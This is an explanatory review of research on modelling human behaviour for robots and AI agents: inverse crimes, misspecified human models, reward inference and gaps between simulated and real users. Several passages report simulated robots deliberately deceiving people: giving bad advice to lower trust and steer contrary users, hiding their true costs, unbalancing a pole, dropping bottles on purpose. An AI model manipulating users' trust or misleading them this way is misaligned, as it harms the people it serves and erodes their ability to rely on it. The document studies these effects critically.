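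## What if the person's behaviour is modelled wrongly too?

The robot in the 2024 town search already knew the soldier's behaviour model, so its success shows only that the inference works when people follow that model. A test in which the robot assumes the same model that generates the simulated person's behaviour can't show whether real people follow it.

### The inverse crime

Applied mathematicians call this kind of test an "inverse crime", a phrase that Wirgin, in *The inverse crime*, traces to a textbook by Colton and Kress. In an inverse problem, they reason back from measurements to a hidden cause, such as from an echo to the shape of the object that produced it. They test a method by choosing a cause, computing the measurements it would produce, and checking whether the method recovers the cause. They commit the inverse crime when they compute the measurements with the same model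 that the method inverts. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) warns that this can make a method's errors look smaller than they are.

Wirgin argues that the crime can still be useful. In one of his examples, the task is to locate a flat mirror from a wave it reflects. Even with a perfect model, a single measurement fits infinitely many positions, each half a wavelength from the next. A second measurement at another frequency can show which position is correct. Testing with the same model reveals this ambiguity, which a mismatch between models might have hidden. The soldier's compliance at complete trust is similarly ambiguous, because it reveals nothing about their weights.

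*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a paper on recovering a simulated object's conductivity, treats the same-model test as a natural first step because failing it points to a fault in the program. The next step is to generate data with an independent model. *AdjointFlow* (2026) does this for a method that reconstructs objects from scattered waves. The method's developers trained it on waves computed with one numerical scheme and tested it on waves computed with cruder ones.

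Same-model tests that only compare methods can be defended, although with simulated people a change of behaviour model can reverse the ranking. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) used one process to create both its training and test images. It argues that a different process might make every method perform worse but should not change their ranking, and the ranking did hold when the researchers varied the blur. By that reasoning, the town search could be wrong about how much people trust an adaptive robot and still be right that they trust it more than a fixed one.

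### Ignoring the robot or doing the opposite

In their 2021 simulation, Guo and colleagues let the robot be wrong about whether a distrustful person ignores it (the disuse model) or does the opposite of what it says (the reverse psychology model). They ran 10,000 missions for each combination of the model the robot assumed and the model the person followed.

The table gives the average mission scores with an accurate robot. Scores are negative because they add up injuries and lost time.

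| Robot's assumption about a distrustful person | Low initial trust (0.33): person ignores / opposes | High initial trust (0.67): person ignores / opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot | −711 / −878 | −700 / −801 |
| Does the opposite | −809 / −768 | −716 / −798 |
| Does the opposite, with a bonus for gaining trust | −763 / −833 | −698 / −801 |

When initial trust is low, wrongly assuming that the person will ignore the robot loses 110 points, and wrongly assuming that they will oppose it loses 98. When initial trust is high, the same errors lose 3 and 16 points, because a trusting person usually follows the robot's advice under either model.

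With the penalties Guo and colleagues used, a wrong decision about the protective gear loses 49 points at a site with a threat and 44 at an empty one. A wrong assumption is therefore about as harmful as two extra mistakes in a mission of 15 sites. The worst score in the table, −878, is lower than the average of about −851 that a team would get by tossing a coin at every site. In that case, the robot gives good advice, but the person at first does the opposite two times in three.

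Better threat detection improved the low-trust scores by 16 to 23 points when the robot assumed the right model of the person's behaviour, but made them slightly worse when it assumed the wrong one.

A designer who doesn't know which model is right can use these scores to choose. If fewer than about 47 per cent of distrustful people do the opposite, the robot scores better on average by assuming they all ignore it. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but none on how often people respond to robots this way.

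### Why a robot would lower trust on purpose

Under the reverse psychology model, a person with trust $t$ takes the advised action with probability $t$ and the other action with probability $1-t$. Recommending an action instead of its alternative therefore changes the probability that the person takes it by

$$t - (1-t) = 2t - 1.$$

At a trust of 0.8, the robot can get the person to take the right action 80 per cent of the time by recommending it. At 0.2, it can do equally well by recommending the wrong action. Very low trust is therefore as useful to the robot as very high trust, and a trust of 0.5 is the least useful because it gives the robot no influence.

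Trust also falls faster than it rises, because a failure counts twice as much as a success in this simulation. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 75, one success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.53, while one failure lowers it to 0.44. Bad advice counts as a failure even if the person does the opposite and stays safe, so it lowers trust further and makes the person easier to steer. The robot that modelled the person as doing the opposite of its advice lowered trust from 0.33 to 0.22 by the end of the mission, while the robot that modelled the person as ignoring its advice raised it to 0.48.

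The disuse model removes this incentive. There, the robot's influence shrinks towards zero along with trust, so an accurate robot always wants more trust.

In this simulation, the robot manipulated people even though it shared their objective. If the person does oppose the robot, the manipulation helps them, with a score of −768 instead of −878. But it harms a person who merely ignores the robot, because they still follow its deliberately bad advice some of the time. Guo and colleagues also worry that people would eventually stop using such a robot, which a simulation of one mission cannot capture.

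The remedy, a bonus for gaining trust, is worth about 30 points at the first site, 15 at the third and 6 at the fifth. When trust is 0.33 and the scan leaves little doubt, misleading a contrary person gains about 15 points. This is less than the initial bonus, so honest advice scores better at first. But it would take five successes in a row to lift trust from 0.33 to 0.5, and by then the bonus has mostly gone. This probably explains why final trust rose only from 0.22 to 0.35. The bonus works better for people whose trust starts just below 0.5.

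The bonus protects against a wrong model. It raises the score by 46 points if the person ignores the robot but lowers it by 65 if the person opposes it. Assuming disuse gives better protection. Whatever the mix of the two types of people, either assuming disuse or assuming opposition without the bonus gives a higher average score than assuming opposition with it.

A contrary person would cause a further problem in the 2024 town search, where the robot also has to infer the objective. At the building with a reading of 0.9, a contrary soldier whose trust is 0.6 overrides any advice 40 per cent of the time, whatever their weights, so their choices contain no information about how they weigh health against time. The robot would still treat those choices as evidence. As in the earlier example with two candidate weights, one rejection of "go in" would make it 99 per cent sure that the soldier's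 health weight is 0.7 rather than 0.3. If the soldier then twice rejected advice to use the vehicle, its confidence in 0.7 would drop to about 9 per cent. The robot would keep changing its advice to suit preferences that the soldier never expressed.

### Other ways to exploit trust

The simulated soldier does not try to infer the robot's objective. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied people who do, and found that a robot can exploit this inference too.

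In the main example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. Both score a point for every plate on the table. Each also loses points for effort, equal to the square of the number of plates it carries in a round, times 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. If the person knows the robot's effort penalty, the robot brings two plates in each round. The robot scores 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, and the person, who carries none, scores 4.

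A person who doesn't know the robot's costs has to infer them from what it does. Losey and Sadigh call the person "trusting" if they assume the robot isn't trying to influence that inference. With such a person, the robot brings only one plate. The person concludes that carrying is hard for it, estimating its cost weight at 0.43 instead of 0.2, and brings two plates in the second round. The robot's score rises to 2.8, the person's falls to 2, and the table has three plates instead of four. A fully rational person who expected low costs would not be misled, but one who had little idea of the robot's costs would be.

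Misleading someone can also leave both sides better off. In a second simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way to convince the person to take over. Both did better than they had with robots that simply pushed. The benefit depended on the person learning from the robot's behaviour. When Losey and Sadigh simulated people who never changed their minds, the trick wasted effort and the robot could do worse than the simpler ones.

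The researchers then asked ten volunteers to balance a pole on a moving cart with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, while the other began by unbalancing the pole. With the second version, people did more of the work and the pole stayed up for less time. They also wrongly concluded that the robot did not want the pole upright, rating that goal 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the helpful version. This is good evidence that people infer objectives from a robot's actions and that a robot can mislead them, but weaker evidence that a planning robot would find this strategy on its own, because the researchers programmed the unbalancing.

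Some newer driving controllers act unpredictably to keep their influence over human drivers. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* notes that once drivers learn that an automated car always gives way, they stop letting it merge. Erratic behaviour prevents this but makes people trust the car less. BAIT's controller balances influence against trust, and people trusted it significantly more than the unpredictable controllers, at similar task performance.

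In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot able to improve someone's state of mind can always use the same means to harm it. They prefer modelling this influence openly to ignoring it, because designers could then restrict it, for example by limiting how fast a robot may change someone's trust. The figures from Guo and colleagues suggest that such a limit would not be enough. Their manipulative robot lowered trust by 0.11 over the mission, while the honest one raised it by 0.15, so the limit would have restricted the honest robot first. A useful restriction would have to compare trust with how good the robot's advice is.

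### How much damage can a small error do?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour. This is tolerable if the inferred objective gets steadily better as the model improves, but learning objectives from behaviour is unreliable if a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that tiny errors can do this, but also that, under certain assumptions, the inferred objective improves steadily with the model.

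The negative result applies to tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the robot's error in inferring the objective is more than half the largest possible. The error is measured as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

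In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes their taste, with values near 0 meaning that they prefer low numbers and values near 1 that they prefer high ones. If the robot sees the person choose 0.9, it uses a noisy-rational model to infer that θ is probably close to 1. But suppose that people with a θ close to 0 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. They would still choose from that interval less than once in a thousand times, so the model is almost perfect. Yet a choice of 0.9 is now far better evidence for a θ near 0, while the robot still infers a θ near 1.

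Such a quirk has to sit exactly on the action that the robot happened to observe. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice and give a condition that excludes it, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

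where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and $D$ is the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the objective.

They tested this on simulated people who underestimated chance, were short-sighted or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers changed the robot's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitated play, the error in the inferred objective shrank without sudden jumps. This is encouraging, but the game had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad.

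The town search does not meet the condition. As a soldier's dislike of the advised action grows, the probability of compliance falls towards $t$ and levels off there, because the soldier may still comply out of trust alone. The curve therefore bends upwards near the bottom, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that learns from people who sometimes follow it out of trust.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error as a distance between parameters, because parameters that are far apart can lead to the same behaviour and parameters that are close can lead to opposite behaviour. In the town search, for example, health weights of 0.52 and 0.54 are much closer together than 0.1 and 0.4, but only 0.52 and 0.54 can lead to different advice. Skalse and Abate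 instead treat two objectives as close when they rank ways of behaving similarly.

By this measure, the standard models offer no useful guarantee if the robot is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future. This is because an objective can contain bonuses and later penalties that cancel at one discount rate. They don't affect behaviour at that rate, so a robot that assumes the person has that rate can't rule them out. At the person's true rate they no longer cancel, and the difference can outweigh everything else in the objective if the bonuses are large enough. A similar argument applies to small errors about the effects of the person's actions.

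These are worst cases over every possible objective. Skalse and Abate note that considering fewer objectives may help, as long as the true one is among them. The town search considers far fewer. It allows only one unknown number, and the soldier thinks about one building at a time, so there is nothing to discount and no terms can cancel.

Errors about consequences can still matter there, as with the participant who thinks the drone exaggerates threats. If a soldier with a health weight of 0.65 treats each accurate reading as half its value, at a reading of 0.9 they choose like someone with a weight of 0.50 who believes the drone. The robot would never recommend the vehicle, although by the soldier's own weights it should at every reading above 0.54.

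A wrong rationality coefficient is also harmful in the town search, although Skalse and Abate report that it does not affect how the inferred objective ranks behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the error only rescales the objective, because someone who chooses more randomly looks like someone to whom everything matters less. But the town search fixes the penalties and makes the two weights sum to 1, so the robot can't shrink both weights together. If the true coefficient is 0.3 and the robot assumes 1, then at a reading of 0.9 a soldier with a health weight of 0.7 looks like one with a weight of 0.58. The robot then recommends the vehicle only from a reading of 0.73, when it should do so from 0.43.

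Systematic biases can do more harm than randomness. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that the biases themselves mattered much less than wrongly treating the people as noisy-rational. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that knows this learns little from the choice, but one that assumes the person is noisy-rational concludes that they value the small reward almost as much as the larger one.

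Sometimes no objective can explain the behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention and searched for the rewards, randomness and discount rate that best explained 100 of the driver's trips. Even the best combination could not capture how the driver behaved. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses another common assumption, that people's way of choosing stays fixed while the robot watches. It infers preferences from someone who is still learning, such as a participant playing a new video game.

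### Can behaviour alone reveal an objective?

One response is to let the robot learn the behaviour model and the objective together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never be enough to learn both.

They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. A soldier who sends for the vehicle at dangerous buildings may dislike injuries and choose sensibly. The soldier may also want to be injured but always choose the option they like least, or want nothing and act from habit, or value each action they take for its own sake. Watching more choices does not help the robot tell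 these pairs apart, because they all predict every choice equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity favours absurd explanations over sensible ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines are enough to encode "this person wants nothing and does this" or "this person wants to do exactly this". Turning a pair into its opposite takes two minus signs. A realistic account of human biases is much longer, because it has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are complex.

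Armstrong and Mindermann say this is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. If researchers can identify a few of these "normative assumptions", a robot may learn the rest from data.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the result and uses supervised learning to find the link between behaviour and objectives. This moves the problem to the training examples, since somebody has to know the objectives behind them. That is easy for a simulated person, but for real people the quality of the examples depends on the method used to find out what they wanted.

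The town search relies on strong assumptions of this kind, since its behaviour model specifies how the soldier chooses. Besides choices, it also has participants' stated preferences and trust ratings as evidence. If someone's trust rises when the vehicle spares them an injury, they probably didn't want to be injured. This inference assumes that people trust advice that serves them, which is a much weaker assumption than a complete formula for their choices. Stated preferences are less reliable than they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

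### When should a robot just obey?

A robot whose model of a person may be wrong could follow the person's orders instead of inferring what they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares these two policies in simulation. A simulated person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The value of each action depends on ten features, and only the person knows how much each feature matters. The obedient robot carries out every order, while the inferring robot uses the orders to estimate what the person values and then takes the action that scores best by that estimate.

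With a correct model, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes. It can correct a bad order because it has learned from earlier ones. When people make more mistakes, the inferring robot's eventual advantage is larger, but it takes longer to reach because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

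The robot's advantage over an obedient one can disappear if its list of features is wrong. A robot that tracked irrelevant features still did better than the obedient one, and obeyed more often than it would have with the right list. A robot that lacked features the person cared about obeyed too rarely and could do worse than if it had always followed orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

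The town robot considers only health and time. A soldier might also dislike calling the vehicle away from another team, and the robot would mistake this for impatience. The harm is limited because the robot only advises and the soldier decides. A wrong inference leads to worse advice and some loss of the soldier's trust in the robot.

A wrong rationality coefficient made no difference to a robot that chose the single most likely set of values, but it changed the actions of one that averaged over its beliefs, as the town robot does. The averaging robot is the best one when its model is right, so it may be worth giving up some performance under ideal conditions for robustness.

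Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one checks whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no other orders. With the right features, it almost always would, because nearly any single order makes sense under some set of values. If it often would not, its model is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

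Bhat and colleagues could run a comparable check on the town search without knowing anyone's weights. For buildings with the same reading and a person with the same trust, $t$, they would add the rate at which the person rejects advice to go in and the rate at which the person rejects advice to use the vehicle. Under the 2024 behaviour model, the sum is $1-t$. For someone who does the opposite when they distrust the robot, it is $2(1-t)$, and for someone who always relies on their own judgement, it is 1. At a trust of 0.6, the three sums are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, far enough apart to distinguish with a moderate amount of data.

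## What have direct comparisons of simulated and real people found?

Several research groups have tested the same system on both simulated and real people. The simulations often mispredicted how well a system would work with real people. These errors matter when deciding whether a robot works well enough to use, but not when choosing between two controllers, as long as the simulation ranks them correctly.

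### Care robots and bodies that could not bend

In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) studied robots that feed people, give them a drink, scratch an itch or wash an arm. They trained a controller for each task on each of two robots, the PR2 and the Jaco, using 50,000 simulated 20-second trials per controller. The simulated person was a man or woman of average build who held one pose during each trial. The pose of the head or arm varied between trials, but the person's height did not, and they never bent at the waist.

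Members of the lab then took the simulated person's place using a virtual-reality headset, and some of the robots failed badly. The PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash, and the Jaco reached behind the wheelchair instead of scratching an arm. The controllers used the position of the person's head or arm joints as input. If someone was taller than the simulated person or leaned to one side, those positions were ones that never occurred in training.

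Erickson and colleagues therefore varied the simulated bodies and retrained all the controllers. They drew torso heights from 50 to 70 cm for men and 44 to 64 cm for women, and started each waist joint at a random angle of up to 10 degrees either way. The revised controllers did about as well as the originals on simulated people. Eight participants then tried both sets in virtual reality. The table gives the success rates.

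| Task | PR2: original, simulated people | PR2: original, real people | PR2: revised, real people | Jaco: original, simulated people | Jaco: original, real people | Jaco: revised, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
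| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

The simulation got two rankings wrong. It showed no real difference between the original and revised controllers, but participants rated the revised ones significantly higher for success, comfort and safety. In simulation, both robots succeeded 46 per cent of the time with the original controllers, but with real people the PR2 succeeded three times as often as the Jaco.

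The PR2 fed people and gave them drinks more successfully than the simulation predicted, probably because the simulated people were less cooperative than the real ones. The simulated people sat still, while real people could move their heads towards the spoon or cup.

The revised bodies were much more varied than the participants, whose torsos measured between 51 and 58 cm. Controllers trained on the revised bodies probably did better because the training included bodies like the participants', not because the simulated population as a whole closely resembled them. Erickson and colleagues report that the simulated and real torso heights no longer differed significantly, but a test with eight people can easily miss a difference.

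The study may slightly favour the revised controllers, because participants first practised each task with a revised controller. The participants were also able-bodied and aged 19 to 24, and no real robot touched them. Even so, a large sample isn't needed to detect failures as obvious as a robot moving away from the person.

### Cooks who expect perfect play

A wrong model of people's behaviour can do harm even if everyone has the same objective. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both of them 20 points.

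Some of the artificial cooks learned by self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves. This trained them to play as if their partner would always make the best move. That assumption can lead to the worst possible outcome in a cooperative game, though it is fairly safe in a competitive one, where an opponent's mistakes only help.

Suppose one pot needs one more onion and a second pot holds finished soup. The best plan is for the human player to add the onion while the artificial cook serves the soup. But the player is standing near the dishes and about to pick one up. The artificial cook predicts that the player will turn round and fetch an onion, so it goes to get a dish too, and nobody fills the pot.

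Carroll and colleagues trained other cooks with a simulated person that imitated recordings of people playing together. They split the recordings in two and fitted a simulated person to each part, one for training the cooks and one for testing them. This is stricter than testing the cooks with the same model they trained with, although both simulated people were the same kind of model.

They also trained a cook with the simulated person used for testing, and it did better than the cook trained with the other simulated person. The gap shows how much testing a system with the model it was trained on can overstate its performance. The effect was more serious for a cook that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. With the exact model of its partner, this cook did better than a planner that expected perfect play. With the model fitted to the other recordings, it lost this advantage and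 could do much worse, because the two cooks got stuck. Someone who tested only with the exact model would therefore have chosen the wrong planner.

Carroll and colleagues then tested the cooks that had learned by practice, but not the planners, with real players. In most of the five kitchens, the cook trained with an imitation of people scored higher than those that had practised only with artificial partners, and in some the difference was significant. Training with the imitation helped even though it was much worse at predicting real players than simulated ones. The simulation had mostly ranked the cooks correctly, but the effect was weaker with real players.

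In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of training AI cooks for Overcooked, a game that they report more than 700 papers have used to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. They tested the cooks with simulated people who imitated real players, then had 73 real people play with cooks trained by six of the methods. The same method came first in both tests. It trains a cook in many different kitchens with a varied group of partners, some of them only half trained. The tests were not identical, because the simulated people played in five kitchens and the real people in two. But the results suggest that tests with simulated players can identify the best cook in this game, even if those players are poor copies of real ones.

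The rules of Overcooked give both players the same objective, but a real player may also care about something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Simulated partners trained only to score points make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might fetch only tomatoes, and a cook trained with those partners then spoils that person's soup. The non-learner in the town search ignores the same kind of objective mismatch. Testing the cook with more partners trained only to score points would not reveal the problem.

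### A trust model that held up

In the table-clearing study by Chen and colleagues, a plan based on a model of people worked with real people. They fitted the model to data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot reaching for each object, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust in the robot.

Chen and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 201 new people, comparing a trust-aware robot that followed the resulting bottles-first plan with a robot that started with the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher, and participants stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. The smaller experiment with a real robot arm produced the same ranking.

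The model's predictions probably benefited from earlier data on how people respond to plans like the two the researchers later compared. The first 222 people had done the same task, and the researchers had deliberately included trials where the robot took the glass early or late.

The experiments give stronger evidence that the plan works than that it works by building trust. Average trust developed in much the same way with both robots. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the robot that began with the glass gained a lot of trust whenever people let it continue. A model that included trust also predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had at least three more parameters.

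Chen and colleagues tested their most surprising plan, in which the robot deliberately drops bottles, only in simulation. In a same-model test of 10,000 runs with a 90 per cent chance of breaking the glass, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. Because the person and robot share an objective, the model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, an assumption the plan itself violates. Someone who suspects that a robot is dropping bottles on purpose might stop it from doing anything at all.

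### Language models that are too easy to work with

Language models make it cheap to simulate people who can hold a conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic these simulated people are, using τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent helps airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the role in 165 tasks. They compared these people with 31 language models given the same tasks and the same agent.

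The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated people, completing 77.8 per cent with those that gave the highest rates. With three human conversations per task, the standard error of the rate for real people is about two percentage points, so the 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

The simulated customers were easier to help. People wrote three words or fewer in 29 per cent of their messages, compared with 1 per cent for the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages and people in 15 per cent. The simulators also gave more details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. In one task, where a customer wanted to return an air purifier, GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns. The human customer answered in fragments, gave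 information only when asked, and took eight turns.

Telling the simulator to be more difficult doesn't easily fix this. Zhou and colleagues told one model to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but it also became more uncertain than real people and showed no more emotion than before. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

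A realistic success rate also does not prove that a simulator is realistic, because its excessive cooperation could raise the rate by as much as its mistakes lower it. The agent did worse than it did with people when it worked with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or to seem human. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role.

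The real participants met only one agent, so the study can't show whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly. They might not if real customers were less patient than simulated ones. Suppose one agent asks ten questions and solves 80 per cent of problems if the customer answers them all, while another asks two questions and solves 75 per cent. Simulated customers who answered every question would rank the first agent higher. But if 3 per cent of real customers gave up at each question, the first agent would solve only 59 per cent of problems and the second 71 per cent. If both agents asked the same number of questions, impatience would lower both scores by the same proportion and the ranking wouldn't change.

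The measure of success is a separate problem. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the database in the correct final state. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 71 per cent of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those it scored as successes. Replacing simulated customers with real ones doesn't help much if the customers' opinions aren't part of the score.

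### Some people are harder to simulate than others

A simulator can be accurate on average for one group and misleading for another. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, so the simulated success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged 50.

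The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with American speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average almost matched the first group's rate but was nearly 11 points too high for the second. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent respectively. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent was more likely to choose the right action but get the details wrong.

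Even for the first group, where the average was accurate, there were errors on individual tasks. Seshadri and colleagues measured the average gap between simulated and real success rates at each difficulty level. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, although the agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

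Part of these gaps comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that can solve a task 20 per cent of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks with a simulated success rate of zero were probably easier than they looked. American participants succeeded on 30.8 per cent of the tasks with a zero rate. But the choice of tasks can't explain the difference between the two dialect groups, because the researchers drew everyone's tasks from the same set.

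An agent's success rate also depends on which language model plays the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Researchers who tested two agents with different simulated customers could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the agents.

### Simulating whether people take advice

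Conversations with customer-service agents reveal little about whether a simulated person would follow a robot's advice. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, studied a decision more like the soldier's. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The answers covered five subjects and began with phrases expressing different levels of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". Wang and Hu gave language models the same questions, but the researchers had to reconstruct which wording went with which question.

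People relied on 83 to 90 per cent of the confident answers, depending on the subject, and on 6 to 15 per cent of the unsure ones. Mistral Small, the most accurate language model in the main comparison, relied on far too few of the confident answers to match people (33 to 53 per cent). Phi 3.5, which Wang and Hu tested with a slightly different method, relied on far too many of the unsure ones (at least 66 per cent in every subject).

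Mistral Small got the main ranking right, since it relied more on answers that sounded more certain. It was much worse at predicting how reliance would differ between subject areas, with an average error of 8.3 percentage points. Assuming no differences at all would have given an error of 4.6, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give about 3.5. Another model, Qwen 72B, correctly predicted that people would rely on confident answers more often in mathematics than in law, but it predicted a difference of 53 points when the actual difference was 7.

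Wang and Hu tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial models. But a more capable model would not necessarily be a better substitute for people. In the customer-service study, Zhou and colleagues found that greater general ability did not reliably make a simulator more realistic, except in OpenAI's GPT series.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, studied another part of the town search, inferring a person's preferences. They tested algorithms that learn someone's preferred writing style over repeated interactions, using 30 people and simulated participants played by GPT-4o. The two groups' results differed, and GPT-4o showed signs of bias and a lack of depth in its writing and judgements. The people also seemed to be biased, so their ratings were not a perfect standard. Gröner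 and Chiou present the study as an illustration of the difficulties rather than a verdict on simulated participants.

### Closer agreement in a simulated kitchen

In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found better agreement in a task where an AI assistant watches someone cook in a simulated kitchen and offers advice. A model that can process images and text plays the cook. Its instructions specify a level of skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions. At certain points, the researchers' program takes control of the cook and makes it skip a step or use the wrong ingredient, so they don't rely on the model to make realistic mistakes.

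In the human study, 45 people cooked with three assistants in the same simulated kitchen and then ranked the assistants. Zheng and colleagues had also used two language models to score the quality of each assistant's advice. The scores agreed with the participants' preferences in 78.5 per cent of the pairwise comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is encouraging evidence about how the systems rank, but three assistants give only three pairs to order. The comparison also tests the scoring method more directly than it tests the simulated cook.

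The simulated cook resembled real people in some ways but not others. On a scale from 0 to 1, its similarity to them was 0.98 in how requests for guidance varied with tolerance for interruptions, 0.88 in how disagreement varied with trust, and 0.77 in how acceptance of suggestions varied with trust. Its similarity was only 0.05 in how often it spoke, because it talked far more than real people did. An assistant that depends on users to explain what they are doing could therefore perform better in the simulation than in a real kitchen.

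The cook's ability can also outweigh the effect of the assistant. In two separate training experiments, the same untrained assistant had a success rate of 33.3 per cent when Gemini 3.7 Flash played the cook and 64.4 per cent when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Training the assistant raised the rates by 8.9 and 3.3 percentage points, much less than the difference between the two cooks. Zheng and colleagues did not test the trained assistants on people.

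Accounting for assistants' response times can also change their ranking. In the main test, every assistant's reply arrived after the same short delay, however long the assistant really took. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest success rate, at 60.9 per cent, and Muse Glimmer scored 40.7 per cent. When Zheng and colleagues used the real delays, the cook carried on working while the assistant prepared its reply. Gemini 4 Argon fell to 33.1 per cent, and Muse Glimmer had the highest rate, at 42.7 per cent. This shows that a simulation can favour a slow assistant if it ignores what people do while they wait, but both tests used simulated cooks, so they don't show which ranking real people would produce.

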